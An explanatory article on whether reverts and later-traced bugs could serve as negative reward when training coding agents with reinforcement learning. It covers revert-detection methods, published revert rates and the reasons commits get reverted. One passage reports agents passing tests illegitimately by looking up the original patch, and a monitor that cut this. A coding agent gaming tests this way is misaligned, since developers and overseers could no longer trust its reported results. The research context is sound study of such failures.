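# Reverted commits and later-discovered bugs as negative reward for coding agents

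## What is the signal, and why would anyone train on it?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project largely by itself, reading files, running commands, editing code and submitting the result. AI labs improve these agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. The score usually comes from automatic tests that run as soon as the agent finishes.

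Software projects also produce feedback long after a change is accepted. A team may revert the change two months later, or trace a newly discovered bug back to it. Both events are evidence against the change, and in principle a laboratory could use them to penalize the agent that wrote it. Whether this would produce better agents depends on how reliably such events identify bad code, and on what else the penalty would discourage.

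### One change, from commit to revert

Most teams keep their code in Git, a version control system that stores a project's history as a chain of commits. Each commit records a set of changes with an author, a date and a short message. To change the main code, a developer opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of commits that colleagues review and then either merge into the main code or close. Developers can still undo a merged change with a revert, a later commit that undoes all or part of an earlier one. Both commits normally stay in the history. The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file.

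Take an invented but ordinary case. An online shop shows prices in the customer's own currency, and for every price it asks a bank's server for the exchange rate, which is slow. On 2 March 2026 a developer asks an agent to speed up the price pages. The agent finds the function that fetches the rate and adds a cache, a store of answers that the program has already looked up:

```python
_rates = {}

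def get_rate(currency):
    if currency not in _rates:
        _rates[currency] = fetch_rate(currency)
    return _rates[currency]
```

The pages get faster and the tests pass, but the code never removes an old rate from the cache. Each test starts the program with an empty cache, so every rate used in testing is new. On the shop's servers, the program runs for weeks and keeps using the first rate it fetched.

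| Date (2026) | Event | Days after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The agent makes its commit and opens a PR | −2 |
| 3 March | All tests pass and a reviewer approves | −1 |
| 4 March | The team merges the PR | 0 |
| 18 March | The change reaches customers in a release | 14 |
| 21 April | A customer reports a charge at a month-old rate | 48 |
| 23 April | A developer commits a fix | 50 |
| 7 May | The team reverts the agent's change | 64 |

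The April fix makes each stored rate expire after one hour. To do this, the developer rewrites the line that begins with `if`. That line came from the agent's commit, so git blame links the fix to the agent. The May revert addresses a different problem. The shop runs several copies of the program, each with its own cache, so a price can change between the basket and the checkout. After a complaint about this, the team accepts slow pages and reverts both the agent's commit and the fix.

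An agent in training would have collected its reward on 3 March.

### What a reward does to an agent

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Strictly speaking, a language model's actions are the small pieces of text it writes one after another, but for the present purpose a whole finished change can count as one action. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to change *a* in situation *s*, where the situation is the task plus the state of the code. Training samples a change, obtains a reward *R* for it, and adjusts the model's weights θ:

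θ ← θ + η (R − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

The gradient term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled change more probable, and η sets the step size. The baseline *b* is the average reward, often taken over several attempts at the same task. The step makes the change more probable if its reward is above average, so that R − b is positive, and less probable if its reward is below average.

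Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the shop's task. Six pass the tests and get a reward of 1 each, and two fail and get 0. The baseline is 0.75, so each passing attempt moves the weights with a factor of +0.25 and each failing one with −0.75. The two failures become less likely even though no reward is below zero. A "negative reward" can therefore be any reward below the baseline, and a penalty for a later revert would work by reducing the reward the attempt got for passing the tests.

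A penalty is evidence against one change but gives little information about the alternatives. Suppose the policy puts 60% on an in-memory cache, 30% on a cache in a shared database and 10% on fetching all rates in a single request. If the in-memory cache receives −0.75, one update with η = 1, applied directly to the scores (logits) behind these probabilities, changes them to about 48%, 40% and 12%. Most of the lost probability goes to the database cache, only because the policy already preferred it to the single request. If that cache also keeps rates forever, the agent has learned very little.

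### Rewards that stop at the merge

Test results are the standard reward. In *Li²SAO* (2026), a fresh container resets the repository to its starting commit, applies the agent's patch, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if every test that should go from failing to passing does so and every test that passed before still passes, and 0 otherwise. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) also used a reward of 0 or 1 based on the final test outcome, with no credit for format or intermediate steps.

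A second kind of reward compares the agent's patch with the one the developers merged. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, SWE-RL, as replacing code execution with a rule-based similarity score. This avoids the work of building a container for each repository, but the reference patch is only as good as the decision to merge it. If the shop's PR entered such a dataset, an agent would get the highest score for reproducing the cache that the team removed in May.

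Learned judges are models that score other models' work. Shum, Hui and colleagues built one that needs no tests, arguing that test results cannot distinguish between two attempts that both pass. In the formula above, if all eight attempts pass, R − b is zero for each of them and the agent learns nothing. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, used judges that operate a finished web page in a live browser, and an evaluating agent that checks a whole codebase against its specification.

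Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used data closer to real project work in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They trained a judge, which they call a critic, on records of developers working with the OpenHands agent. Their labels were whether the PR was merged and "code survival", the share of the agent's added or modified lines that remain in the final merged diff. Code survival therefore doesn't measure what happens after the merge. The shop's cache would score 1 on 4 March and still score 1 after the revert.

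All these rewards are available at or before the merge, partly because a training run needs scores for a great many attempts quickly. A harder obstacle to using later evidence is that most training attempts take place in copies of old repositories and are never merged. Of the eight attempts at the shop's task, at most one could go to customers, so the other seven have no later history to observe. Even the tests often come from a merged PR. The pipeline that the Qwen Team used splits the PR into a repair and its tests, then checks that the tests fail without the repair and pass with it.

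### Faults that only use reveals

Faulty changes can pass their tests and be merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for performance problems and found that only one in nine included a test of the performance property itself. In most of the fixes, the merged tests also pass on the unfixed code, so passing them is no evidence that the fix worked.

Some bugs appear only when events happen in a particular order. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the open-source project goose. Code added in one commit held a lock, which lets only one part of a program use some data at a time, while it waited for a call that might need the same lock. When the call did need it, each waited for the other and the program hung. A later PR fixed this by copying the needed names and releasing the lock before making the call. Someone reading the original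 lines could easily have missed the bug.

Other problems affect whoever works on the code next. In experiments with four benchmarks and four frontier models, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) gave agents a task that built on code written by either an agent or a human. Building on agent code lowered the success rate more often than building on human code, though the effect varied by model and type of task. Even in these chains of only two steps, a reward given at the first merge would miss the drop in success.

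Less clean evidence suggests that test success and real-world success also differ more generally. Wang and colleagues trained a critic only on benchmark tasks and applied it to real sessions, where its AUC was 0.48 for predicting merges and 0.45 for code survival. AUC is the chance that a critic ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Critics trained on real sessions mostly did better, and the best reached 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that passing tests is misaligned with real outcomes. But benchmark tasks also differ from real sessions in having a single request and no human replies, and a critic could fail on real sessions for that reason alone.

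Agents can also pass tests by illegitimate means. The Qwen Team found that a model trained without a monitor for shortcuts, such as looking up the original patch, both passed the tests and triggered the monitor in 28.57% of attempts, averaged over three benchmarks. With the monitor active during training, the figure fell to 0.56%. Later outcomes are attractive as a reward partly because there is no original patch to look up for a complaint that a customer will make seven weeks later.

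Researchers already collect such outcomes to compare agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged PRs for 90 days each and found that projects reverted work by OpenAI's Codex at about half the human rate and work by Cognition's Devin at about 1.3 times the human rate. Differences of that size would be useful for training if they reflect the quality of the code and not the kinds of task people give each agent.

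### A decision and an inference

The revert of 7 May and the bug trace of 23 April both point to the agent's commit, but they are different kinds of evidence. A revert records a team's decision to remove a change. Once someone has found the revert, there is rarely doubt that it happened, but the reason is often unclear, and a fault is only one possibility. A traced bug was a fault, since somebody repaired it, but which commit caused it is an inference. The usual tool for making that inference is SZZ, a family of algorithms named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, which works back from the bug-fixing commit to a suspected bug-introducing commit. There has been plenty of room for error in this step. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) presents a method that beat all previous ones on four datasets by at least nine percentage points of F1, a combined measure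 of wrong and missed answers.

So it is worth keeping two words apart. A *harmful* change is a merged change that introduced a fault, whether or not anyone ever finds it. A *flagged* change is one that somebody later reverted or to which somebody traced a bug, rightly or wrongly. A penalty falls on flagged changes, and the hope is that it mostly lands on harmful ones. Here are 100 merged changes with figures made up for the purpose:

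| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful changes that get flagged, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless changes that get flagged, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are harmful, here 6 of 15, or 40%. Most penalties in this project would therefore fall on harmless changes, even though only 10% of harmless changes are flagged.

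Precision depends on how common harm is. With *h* for the share of harmful changes, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false alarm rate,

precision = s·h / (s·h + f·(1 − h))

If 30 of the 100 changes were harmful and the other two rates stayed the same, there would be 18 correct flags and 7 false ones, raising precision to 72%. The same detection method can therefore seem more precise in a careless project simply because more of its changes are harmful. A real project can directly observe only the bottom row of the table. Filling in the rows above requires knowing about faults that nobody may have found yet.

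### Has anyone trained on it?

Nobody appears to have publicly reported training a coding agent with reverts or SZZ labels as a penalty. Masud and colleagues reviewed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorted their rewards into five types: execution, similarity, retrieval, coverage and preference. None of the rewards in their paper-by-paper map is based on reverts or later defects. The survey left out work that treats its reward as routine, and companies disclose little about the rewards they use, so private use remains possible.

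Cognition and the training company Applied Compute have, however, used traced bugs to train a reviewer. They used reinforcement learning to build SWE-check, a model that looks for bugs in a change a developer has just made. According to Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026), the training data map commits in public repositories to the problems they introduced. One example is the goose deadlock, which was traced from the later PR that fixed it. The model starts at the faulty commit and reports the bugs it sees. Its basic reward is ½P + R, where P is the share of its reports that match known bugs and R is the share of known bugs that it reports. If a commit has no known bug and the model reports nothing, P and R both count as 1, so the model earns the full basic reward even if the commit contains a bug that nobody has discovered yet.

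The result suggests that a model can learn from such labels. Feng and colleagues report that SWE-check's gap in F1 to the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 shrank from 0.09 to zero on held-out examples from the same data, and from 0.49 to 0.29 on bugs from Cognition's own codebase. But SWE-check is rewarded for finding other people's mistakes, and whoever wrote the commit is not penalised. Learning to recognise a deadlock may not be the same as learning to avoid writing one.

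Developers who have trained coding agents on real-world outcomes have used outcomes that arrive early. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 3,673 pieces of work whose code had fully survived to the merge, and it then solved 252 of 500 benchmark tasks, up from 233. This modest gain came from imitating successes, with no penalty for failures. The Qwen Team did use negative signals, which came from engineers' replies to a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. One of the team's examples of a negative reply is "no, revert it", which asks for a revert minutes after the edit, before any customer has seen the code. The company Cursor also trains its Composer model on user responses, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this feedback arrives in under an hour.

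## How are reverts found, and how common are they?

To penalize an agent for a revert, a laboratory has to link the commit that undid a change to the commit that made it. Git has no dedicated field for this link, so researchers reconstruct it from commit messages, branch names or the changed lines. Their results range from about 1 to 145 reverts per 1,000 pull requests, and much of that spread comes from the detection rules.

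### The message that Git drafts

When a developer runs the command `git revert`, Git drafts a message for the new commit. For the shop's cache it might look like this:

```
Revert "Cache exchange rates"

This reverts commit 4c1d09e7b2a85f36d0e9c7714ab3f2586d90e1bc.
```

The 40-character code is a hash that identifies exactly one commit. *Why are Commits being Reverted?* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) searched the histories of six projects for messages that begin with `Revert "` and later give a full hash. This search produces few false matches and shows which commit the developer undid.

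Searching for full hashes works only if developers leave the draft message alone. According to Git's manual, the command opens the message for editing by default when someone runs it from a terminal. With the option `--no-commit`, it changes the files but leaves the developer to commit them and write a message. The option `--reference` replaces the full hash with a short one, plus the old commit's title and date, so the search misses these reverts. According to the change note for Git's *revert* command, this option lets developers use the new title to explain why the old commit was a mistake.

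Developers can also revert a whole merge. The revert message then names the merge commit, so finding the agent's commit requires looking up which commits came in with that merge.

### GitHub's revert branches

GitHub has a button that prepares the revert of a merged PR. It creates a branch whose name is `revert-` followed by the old PR's number and branch name. *Rise of the Overnight Agents* (Gupta, 2026) counted only these branches, using data from Greptile, a code-review company that Gupta co-founded.

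The number identifies the reverted PR, however many commits it contained. But the count excludes every revert that a developer prepares on the command line or in a branch with another name. It can also include revert PRs that a team opened but decided not to merge.

### The word "revert"

A search for the word "revert" finds reverts with more varied wording. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) searched Linux kernel commit messages for the word followed by a hash. Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026) counted merged PRs with "revert" in the title and a reference to another PR's number or title. Both searches require a reference to a particular change, and they miss reverts described in other words, such as "back out the rate cache" or "restore old pricing code".

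A commit message that says "revert" without linking to the original commit shows that somebody undid something, but not what. *Not All Agents Are Equal* relied on the wording of messages in this way. For each merged PR, it took the file with the most changes and looked for revert-style messages among the commits that touched that file in the next 90 days. If the shop's cache was in a busy file called `prices.py`, a revert of somebody else's rounding change in April would count against the agent.

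### Comparing the lines

Comparing the contents of commits can find reverts that can't be traced from their messages. In *Characterizing and identifying reverted commits* (2019), Yan, Xia and colleagues used this method as well as searching for standard revert messages. They compared each commit with every later one, file by file. If the later commit removed exactly the lines the earlier one had inserted in a file, and inserted exactly the lines the earlier one had removed, they labelled the earlier commit as reverted. In the Hadoop project, this identified the commits undone by a commit whose message mentioned a revert but included no hash.

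A commit counts as reverted if a developer undoes its changes to a single file, even if it changed twenty. The changes within that file must match exactly, so the comparison finds nothing if a developer removes only nine of ten inserted lines, or if a colleague renamed a variable in one of them before the revert. The comparison can also match changes that nobody regretted, such as a debugging option that one developer switches on and another later switches off. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, chose not to use reverts as a main outcome because they can come from redesign and other maintenance as well as defects.

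*Quick remedy commits and their impact on mining software repositories* (Wen, Nagy and colleagues, 2021) separates full reverts, in which the second commit exactly mirrors the files and lines of the first, from partial reverts, which mirror only some of them. The histories of 100 Java projects contained 5,083 full reverts and 958 partial ones, or about one partial revert in every six. Wen and colleagues compared only neighbouring commits, however. A complete revert is harder to make after two months of other people's edits, so the partial share may well be higher for later reverts.

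The same study found many reverts that had nothing to do with late discoveries. Wen and colleagues looked for "quick remedy commits", which developers make within five minutes of their own previous commit to correct it. Of the 458 they confirmed by hand, 58 were reverts. Some undid changes that had caused a bug or a failing test, and others undid commits that included files by mistake. In a project that uses PRs, much of this happens before the merge, so a search for late outcomes should start from merged changes, not every commit on every branch.

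### Code that returns, repeats or loses its author

Developers sometimes restore code they have reverted. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a Hadoop developer reverted a correct bug fix in the next commit because the original commit message lacked the bug report number. Wen and colleagues also saw developers switch the same change back and forth within a few commits.

Git titles the revert of a revert "Reapply". A search for messages that begin with "Revert" misses it, so the original change stays marked as reverted even though its code is back. If the search accepts any title, it marks the first revert as a reverted commit, which could lead to a penalty for whoever made it. To avoid both errors, a laboratory needs to follow each chain of reverts to its last commit.

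Developers can also revert the same change more than once. Android developers keep separate branches for different releases, and Shimagaki and colleagues describe a faulty commit that developers reverted once on each of two branches. Both reverts appeared in the main history after the branches were merged. In the Android Lollipop data, 970 reverting commits undid only 876 different commits, so applying a penalty for every reverting commit would punish some changes more than once.

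Many teams squash a PR when they merge it, which replaces its commits with a single new one that has a new hash and may not name the agent. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found only 843 commits by Codex in an archive of more than 180 million repositories, while a separate dataset lists 814,522 Codex PRs. The paper attributes the gap to squashed merges. A later revert refers to the squashed commit, so a lab that stored only the hashes of its agent's original commits would never connect the revert to them.

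### The reported rates

| Study | What it counted | Humans, or all authors | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shimagaki and colleagues | Commits in six projects; standard message with full hash | 0.6–5.1% | – |
| Yan and colleagues | Commits in ten Java projects; standard message or one file exactly undone | 2.5% | – |
| *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* | Hand-written Linux patches; "revert" with a hash | 2.8% | – |
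| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits by three agents and by humans in the same projects | 0.9–1.6% | 0.2–1.4% |
| Microsoft | Merged PRs in one repository; "revert" and a reference in the title | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Gupta | Merged PRs at Greptile's customers; GitHub revert branch | 0.27% | 0.12–0.35% |
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | Merged PRs in public repositories; revert-style message on the most-changed file within 90 days | 11.5% | 6.1–14.5% |

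Revert rates differ a lot between projects, even under a single rule for finding reverts. In the data from Shimagaki and colleagues, developers reverted 2.9% and 5.1% of commits in two Sony Mobile projects, but only 0.6% to 1.5% in four open-source projects. Rates also differ by how patches are made. Linux developers reverted 2.81% of hand-written patches, but only 0.27% and 0.32% of two groups of tool-assisted patches.

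In the code-review tool Gerrit, Shimagaki and colleagues found that developers had reverted 0.6% of commits, while Yan and colleagues, who compared the content of commits as well as their messages, found 1.5%. The gap suggests that searching for standard messages alone can miss a good part of the reverts, but the two studies cover different stretches of Gerrit's history, so we can't tell from it exactly how many more reverts content comparison finds.

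Revert rates differ between agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's PRs and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for GitHub Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. Gupta also found the lowest rate for Codex and the highest for Devin. Per 1,000 merged PRs, the rates were 1.19 for Codex, 1.80 for Claude, 2.72 for humans, 3.41 for Cursor's background agent and 3.50 for Devin. The two studies used very different rules to identify reverts, so their agreement on the extremes makes it less likely that the rules alone produced the order.

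The agreement is weaker than it looks. Gupta's rates for Codex, Cursor and Devin correspond to only about 31, 25 and 39 reverts. With so few reverts, chance could explain why the Cursor and Devin rates differ from the human rate, but not why the Codex rate does. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, the human PRs came from 810 repositories that also contained 9,750 agent PRs. The Codex rate is based on 17,756 PRs, so at least 8,000 of them came from repositories with no human PRs for comparison.

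The statistical tests in *Not All Agents Are Equal* also assume that PRs from the same repository are independent. This kind of assumption can greatly change the results, as Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, a study of later edits. When they treated lines as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories, but in only 3 once they accounted for lines coming from the same repository.

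Khosravani and Mockus compared agent and human commits within the same projects. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. For the coding tool Aider, the rates were 0.17% and 0.90%. Developers reverted the OpenHands agent's commits more often than human ones, at 1.38% against 1.03%. Khosravani and Mockus suspect that OpenHands does more of its work in new projects, where developers experiment more.

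### Why one human rate is forty times the other

*Not All Agents Are Equal* reports that projects reverted 11.5% of human PRs, or 115 per 1,000, which is about 42 times Gupta's figure of 2.72 per 1,000. The gap is surely too large to be explained by human developers being more careless in 2025 than in 2026.

Microsoft found that developers reverted 33 of 4,251 merged PRs in dotnet/runtime, a large and busy public repository, excluding PRs written by Copilot's coding agent. That rate of 0.78% is roughly 3 times Gupta's 0.27% and a fifteenth of the 11.5% in *Not All Agents Are Equal*. One repository isn't conclusive, but it suggests that 11.5% is more unusual than 0.27%.

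The likeliest explanation is that many of the reverts behind the 11.5% were reverts of something else. Suppose that a file receives *n* further commits in 90 days, that each has a chance *r* of being a revert, and that none of these reverts concerns the PR in question. If the commits are independent, the PR still gets flagged with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 1% and n = 12, or about one commit a week, the result is 11.4%, so unrelated reverts could account for the whole human rate of 11.5%. Nobody has measured how much of it they do account for. The rule must also have caught genuine reverts, since a full revert of a PR nearly always touches its most-changed file. The 11.5% is best read as the share of human PRs whose most-changed file was touched by any revert within 90 days.

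File activity doesn't explain the differences between agents as easily. If it were the only factor, Copilot would have had the lowest rate, because the files it changed received the fewest later commits, but its rate was slightly above the human rate. Codex's rate was about half the human rate, even though the files it changed received slightly more later commits than the files humans changed.

Gupta's figure is too low because it leaves out reverts made without GitHub's button and because the observation window was short. The PRs date from 15 March to 14 April 2026 and the article from 5 May, so Gupta could have watched the earliest PRs for at most 51 days and the latest for at most 21. The data also come from Greptile's customers, whose PRs had all gone through an automatic review that may have stopped some bad changes before the merge.

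### Reverts inside a pull request

Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick* that 2.66% of 33,580 agent PRs "contain at least one reverting commit", with rates from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. This is not the share of merged PRs that teams later reverted, although the paper could suggest that by describing reverted changes as ones judged unsuitable "after integration".

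But developers and agents normally add commits to a PR before it is merged. A reverting commit in a PR undoes either an earlier step of the same PR or, if the whole PR is a revert, older work that may be someone else's. The total also seems to include unmerged PRs, since *Not All Agents Are Equal* lists almost the same number of PRs by the same five agents, 33,596, of which 24,014 were merged. The 2.66% therefore doesn't belong in the table above. Even the ranking of the agents may reflect working habits, because an agent that pushes every step as a separate commit has more chances to record a revert than one that submits a single finished commit.

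### A rule that a team could defend

No single search is good enough to set a reward, but a laboratory with access to the repository can combine them:

1. At the merge, store the PR's number, the hash of the resulting commit on the main branch, and the lines that the PR added and removed. Squashing then can't break the link.
2. Among later commits on the main branch, collect those that mention the stored number or hash, in full or shortened, along with a word such as "revert", "undo" or "back out". Add merged PRs from GitHub's revert branches, and any commit that deletes most of the agent's remaining lines.
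3. For each candidate, use git blame to find which of the agent's lines still existed just before it. Calculate what share of them it deletes and whether the old lines return. If there is no explicit reference and the old code doesn't return, record a rewrite and not a revert.
4. Follow the code to the end of the observation window. Cancel the flag if the same code returns unchanged, and keep it if the code returns only after a repair. Count reverts of one change on several branches as one event.
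5. Have people check a sample of the results, including changes that the rule did not flag.

The last step is hard because reverts are rare. Suppose the rule flags 1% of changes, and reviewers read 300 unflagged ones without finding a missed revert. They can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of unflagged changes were reverted. The true number of reverts could still be twice what the rule found. Reviewers can search more efficiently by checking the unflagged changes most likely to have been reverted, such as those whose lines disappeared within a few weeks.

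How easily a rule finds the shop's revert of 7 May depends on how the developer made it. Suppose the function originally had a single line, `return fetch_rate(currency)`, which the agent replaced with four. If the developer reverts the April fix and then the agent's commit with two ordinary `git revert` commands, almost any rule finds both reverts. But a developer in a hurry might use `--no-commit`, undo both changes in one commit and call it "Fetch a fresh rate for every price". All the message searches would then fail. The exact comparison of content would also fail, because the April fix had rewritten one of the agent's four lines.

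On 7 May, three of the agent's lines remained. The new commit deletes all three and restores the old line, so the combined rule still records a full revert, 64 days after the merge. It does not count the April fix as a revert, since that fix changed one line and restored none. If customers had never complained about prices changing before the checkout, the team would have kept the repaired cache, and a search for reverts would have missed that the agent's change had charged a customer at a month-old rate.

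## Why do commits get reverted?

A penalty for reverts makes sense only if the reverted code was at fault. Teams also revert good code, for example because a customer dropped a feature or a supplier delivered a permanent fix. In some projects, most reverts with a known reason are of this kind.

### Thirteen reasons

Shimagaki and colleagues give the most detailed list of reasons, from a study of two Sony Mobile phone projects, two Android releases and two smaller tools, Gerrit and git-repo. They call a reason internal if it comes from the people who wrote, reviewed or submitted the change, and external if it comes from other teams, suppliers or users.

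| Reason | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal** | | |
| Compilation error | The change stopped the software from building | The build failed for one type of processor |
| Incomplete fix | The change solved only part of a problem | The team needed more tests of phone updates |
| Introducing bugs | The change caused a fault or failed a later test | YouTube crashed on launch |
| Wrong direction | The author misunderstood how to solve the problem | The fix belonged in a different layer of the system |
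| Mis-operation of delivery | Someone made a mistake in submitting the change | The message gave the wrong bug number |
| Delivery process | The change had to move to another branch | A developer copied it to an internal branch first |
| **External** | | |
| Temporary workaround | An official fix replaced a stopgap | The makers of a video library repaired it |
| Unnecessary feature | The requirements changed | Nobody needed the feature any more |
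| Obsolete solution | The design no longer fitted, or a better one arrived | The team had committed a better fix |
| Refactor | Restructuring elsewhere made the code redundant | All callers had moved to a newer function |
| User feedback | Users or outside testers reported a problem | Phones failed to start in quality testing |
| Unmatched baseline | Imported code clashed with the team's own | An unused imported feature got in the way |
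| Investigation | The code was only there for debugging | A developer removed debug messages |

The list took four rounds of classification. Shimagaki, who had worked on the first Sony project, read all 513 of its revert messages, starting with a list of the reasons that an earlier study had found for rejected patches. In the second round, the researchers applied the list to the other five projects and split categories that were too broad. They separated "user feedback" from "introducing bugs" because users and other teams took much longer to find bugs than a team's own testers did.

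For the third round, the researchers asked 30 developers from the second Sony project about particular reverts. Twenty replied, and their answers matched the researchers' reading of 71 of 81 reverts. Other answers showed that the researchers had been using one category, "requirement change", for both features that a customer had dropped and designs that no longer worked because another component had changed. Finally, the researchers searched code-review discussions for reasons missing from the commit messages and found explanations for another 124 reverts in Android and 9 at Sony.

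Even so, they could classify only 47% of the reverting commits. They found a reason for 79% and 76% of those in the two Sony projects but only 27% and 33% in the two Android releases, where many commit messages contain little beyond the text Git generates. One Android developer wrote in a review, "I can't remember what the original reason for the revert was".

### Two companies, opposite reasons

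At Sony, 80% and 86% of the classified reverts had external reasons, while 71% and 72% of those in the Android releases had internal ones. Sony's developers built on code from Google and Qualcomm, which often changed and broke Sony's additions. They also wrote temporary workarounds for faults in that code and removed them when the supplier fixed the fault. Workarounds for outside components accounted for 17% to 31% of Sony's reverted commits.

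These shares change how the projects compare. The table below shows each project's revert rate multiplied by its internal share, assuming the unclassified reverts had the same mix of reasons as the classified ones. The last column gives the possible range without that assumption, from the rate if every unclassified revert was external to the rate if every one was internal.

| Project | Reverts per 1,000 commits | Internal share of classified reverts | Internal reverts per 1,000 commits | Possible range |
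|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony X | 29 | 20% | 6 | 4–10 |
| Sony Y | 51 | 14% | 7 | 5–18 |
| Android Lollipop | 12 | 71% | 8 | 2–11 |
| Android Marshmallow | 15 | 72% | 11 | 3–13 |

Sony X had about twice as many reverts per commit as Android Marshmallow, but only about half as many for internal reasons. Applying the same penalty for every revert would therefore have penalized authors most on the projects where they were least often responsible.

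But the ranges overlap, so the order could be reversed. The assumption is weakest for Android, where about 70% of the reverts have no known reason. Developers may be more likely to explain a revert when the change broke the build than when nobody needs the feature any more. If so, the Android figures for internal reverts are too high. Shimagaki and colleagues point out that most Android reverts came within days, which fits internal reasons better.

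### Why agents' changes get undone

Those six projects predate coding agents. Oukay and colleagues examined 500 reverting commits in agents' pull requests by hand and sorted the reasons into eight categories with 25 themes. The largest category was side effects and overengineering (22.33%), just ahead of functional incorrectness (22.13%). Code quality accounted for 17.71% and dependency problems for 12.47%. The researchers conclude that agents struggle mainly with the scope and context of a change, and less with purely functional defects.

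That conclusion depends heavily on how they defined the categories. The percentages fit counts of 111, 110, 88 and 62 out of 497 commits, so a single commit probably separates the top two. The largest category also combines unintended side effects with overengineering. An unintended side effect, such as a change to the login page that breaks password resets, is a functional defect by most definitions, and Shimagaki and colleagues would have classified it as "introducing bugs". Overengineered code does more than the task needs, or has a more complicated design, but it may work perfectly. If most of the 111 commits undid side effects, functional defects would be the main reason for reverts after all.

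Many of these reverts probably also happened before the merge. Code quality may be a common reason because reviewers ask for cleaner code at that stage. It is less clear whether teams would remove untidy but working code two months after the merge.

### Which reasons should count against the author?

Whether the reason for a revert is internal or external is a poor guide to whether the code was faulty. Internal reasons include a wrong bug number and mis-operation of delivery, which was the second most common internal reason at Sony but hardly affects how the software behaves. User feedback counts as external, although users often report real bugs. For example, the online shop reverted its agent's cache because a customer complained that prices changed before checkout, and that revert would count as external.

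A better test is whether the change was already wrong when the team merged it, and whether the author could have known. Applied to both lists of reasons, it gives roughly this:

| Treatment | Reasons |
|---|---|
| Count against the author | Compilation error, incomplete fix, introducing bugs, bugs reported by users, functional incorrectness, unintended side effects |
| Do not count | Delivery process, temporary workaround, unnecessary feature, obsolete solution, refactor, unmatched baseline, investigation |
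| Disputed | Wrong direction, mis-operation of delivery, overengineering, code quality, dependency management |

Some commits are reverted because they were only temporary workarounds. When a supplier's module crashes a phone, for example, a workaround lets the team keep testing until the fix arrives, and the team then removes it as planned. If a penalty ignored the reason for a revert, a coding agent would lose reward for these removals and would learn to avoid workarounds or to write ones that are hard to remove.

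Some entries in the first two rows need exceptions. Two changes can each build on their own but fail once both are in the main code, even though neither author made an obvious mistake. An "obsolete solution" may have been sound until a library changed, or it may have been a clumsy fix that a colleague soon replaced with a better one. Only the clumsy fix should count against the author.

In the disputed cases, whether the agent should be penalized depends on what it had been told. Suppose the shop's agent had answered the request for faster price pages with a general caching system that supported three kinds of storage. The pages would be fast, but the team would have to maintain hundreds of lines of code it never wanted. A penalty is reasonable if the team's instructions asked for small changes, but otherwise it mostly teaches the agent one team's preferences. Misunderstood requirements raise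 the same problem, since the request may have been ambiguous. A laboratory could show the original request to several developers who don't know the outcome, and apply the penalty only if most of them interpret it differently from the agent.

The shop's actual revert is also disputed. If a configuration file in the repository showed that the shop runs several copies of the program, the agent should have foreseen the inconsistent prices. If only the operations staff knew, the agent could only have found out by asking.

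Researchers have similarly sorted pull requests that teams closed without merging. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 of them and attributed 35.7% to failures by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% had causes such as duplicate work or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. The paper advises treating cases without an agent failure separately or leaving them out of evaluations. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), only 133 of 600 rejections (22%) were for reasons related to the code itself. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that reviewers rejected a few changes because an AI had written them and no human had reviewed or understood them well enough.

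These shares don't apply directly to reverts. A pull request can fail because nobody looks at it, whereas somebody has to decide to revert a commit. But the studies suggest that a negative decision about an agent's work is often weak evidence about the quality of its code.

### Can a language model find the reason?

Sorting reverts by hand is too slow for a training run, so a laboratory would want a model to do it. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the closest published attempt in *ReDef*, a dataset of defective and clean code changes from 22 large C and C++ projects. They collected 6,257 single-function changes that a later commit had reverted by hash. For each one, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the messages of both commits and the function before and after the original change. The model classified each change as a failed or incomplete fix, a newly introduced bug, or something else. It voted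 three times, and a change stayed in the dataset only if none of the three votes was for "something else".

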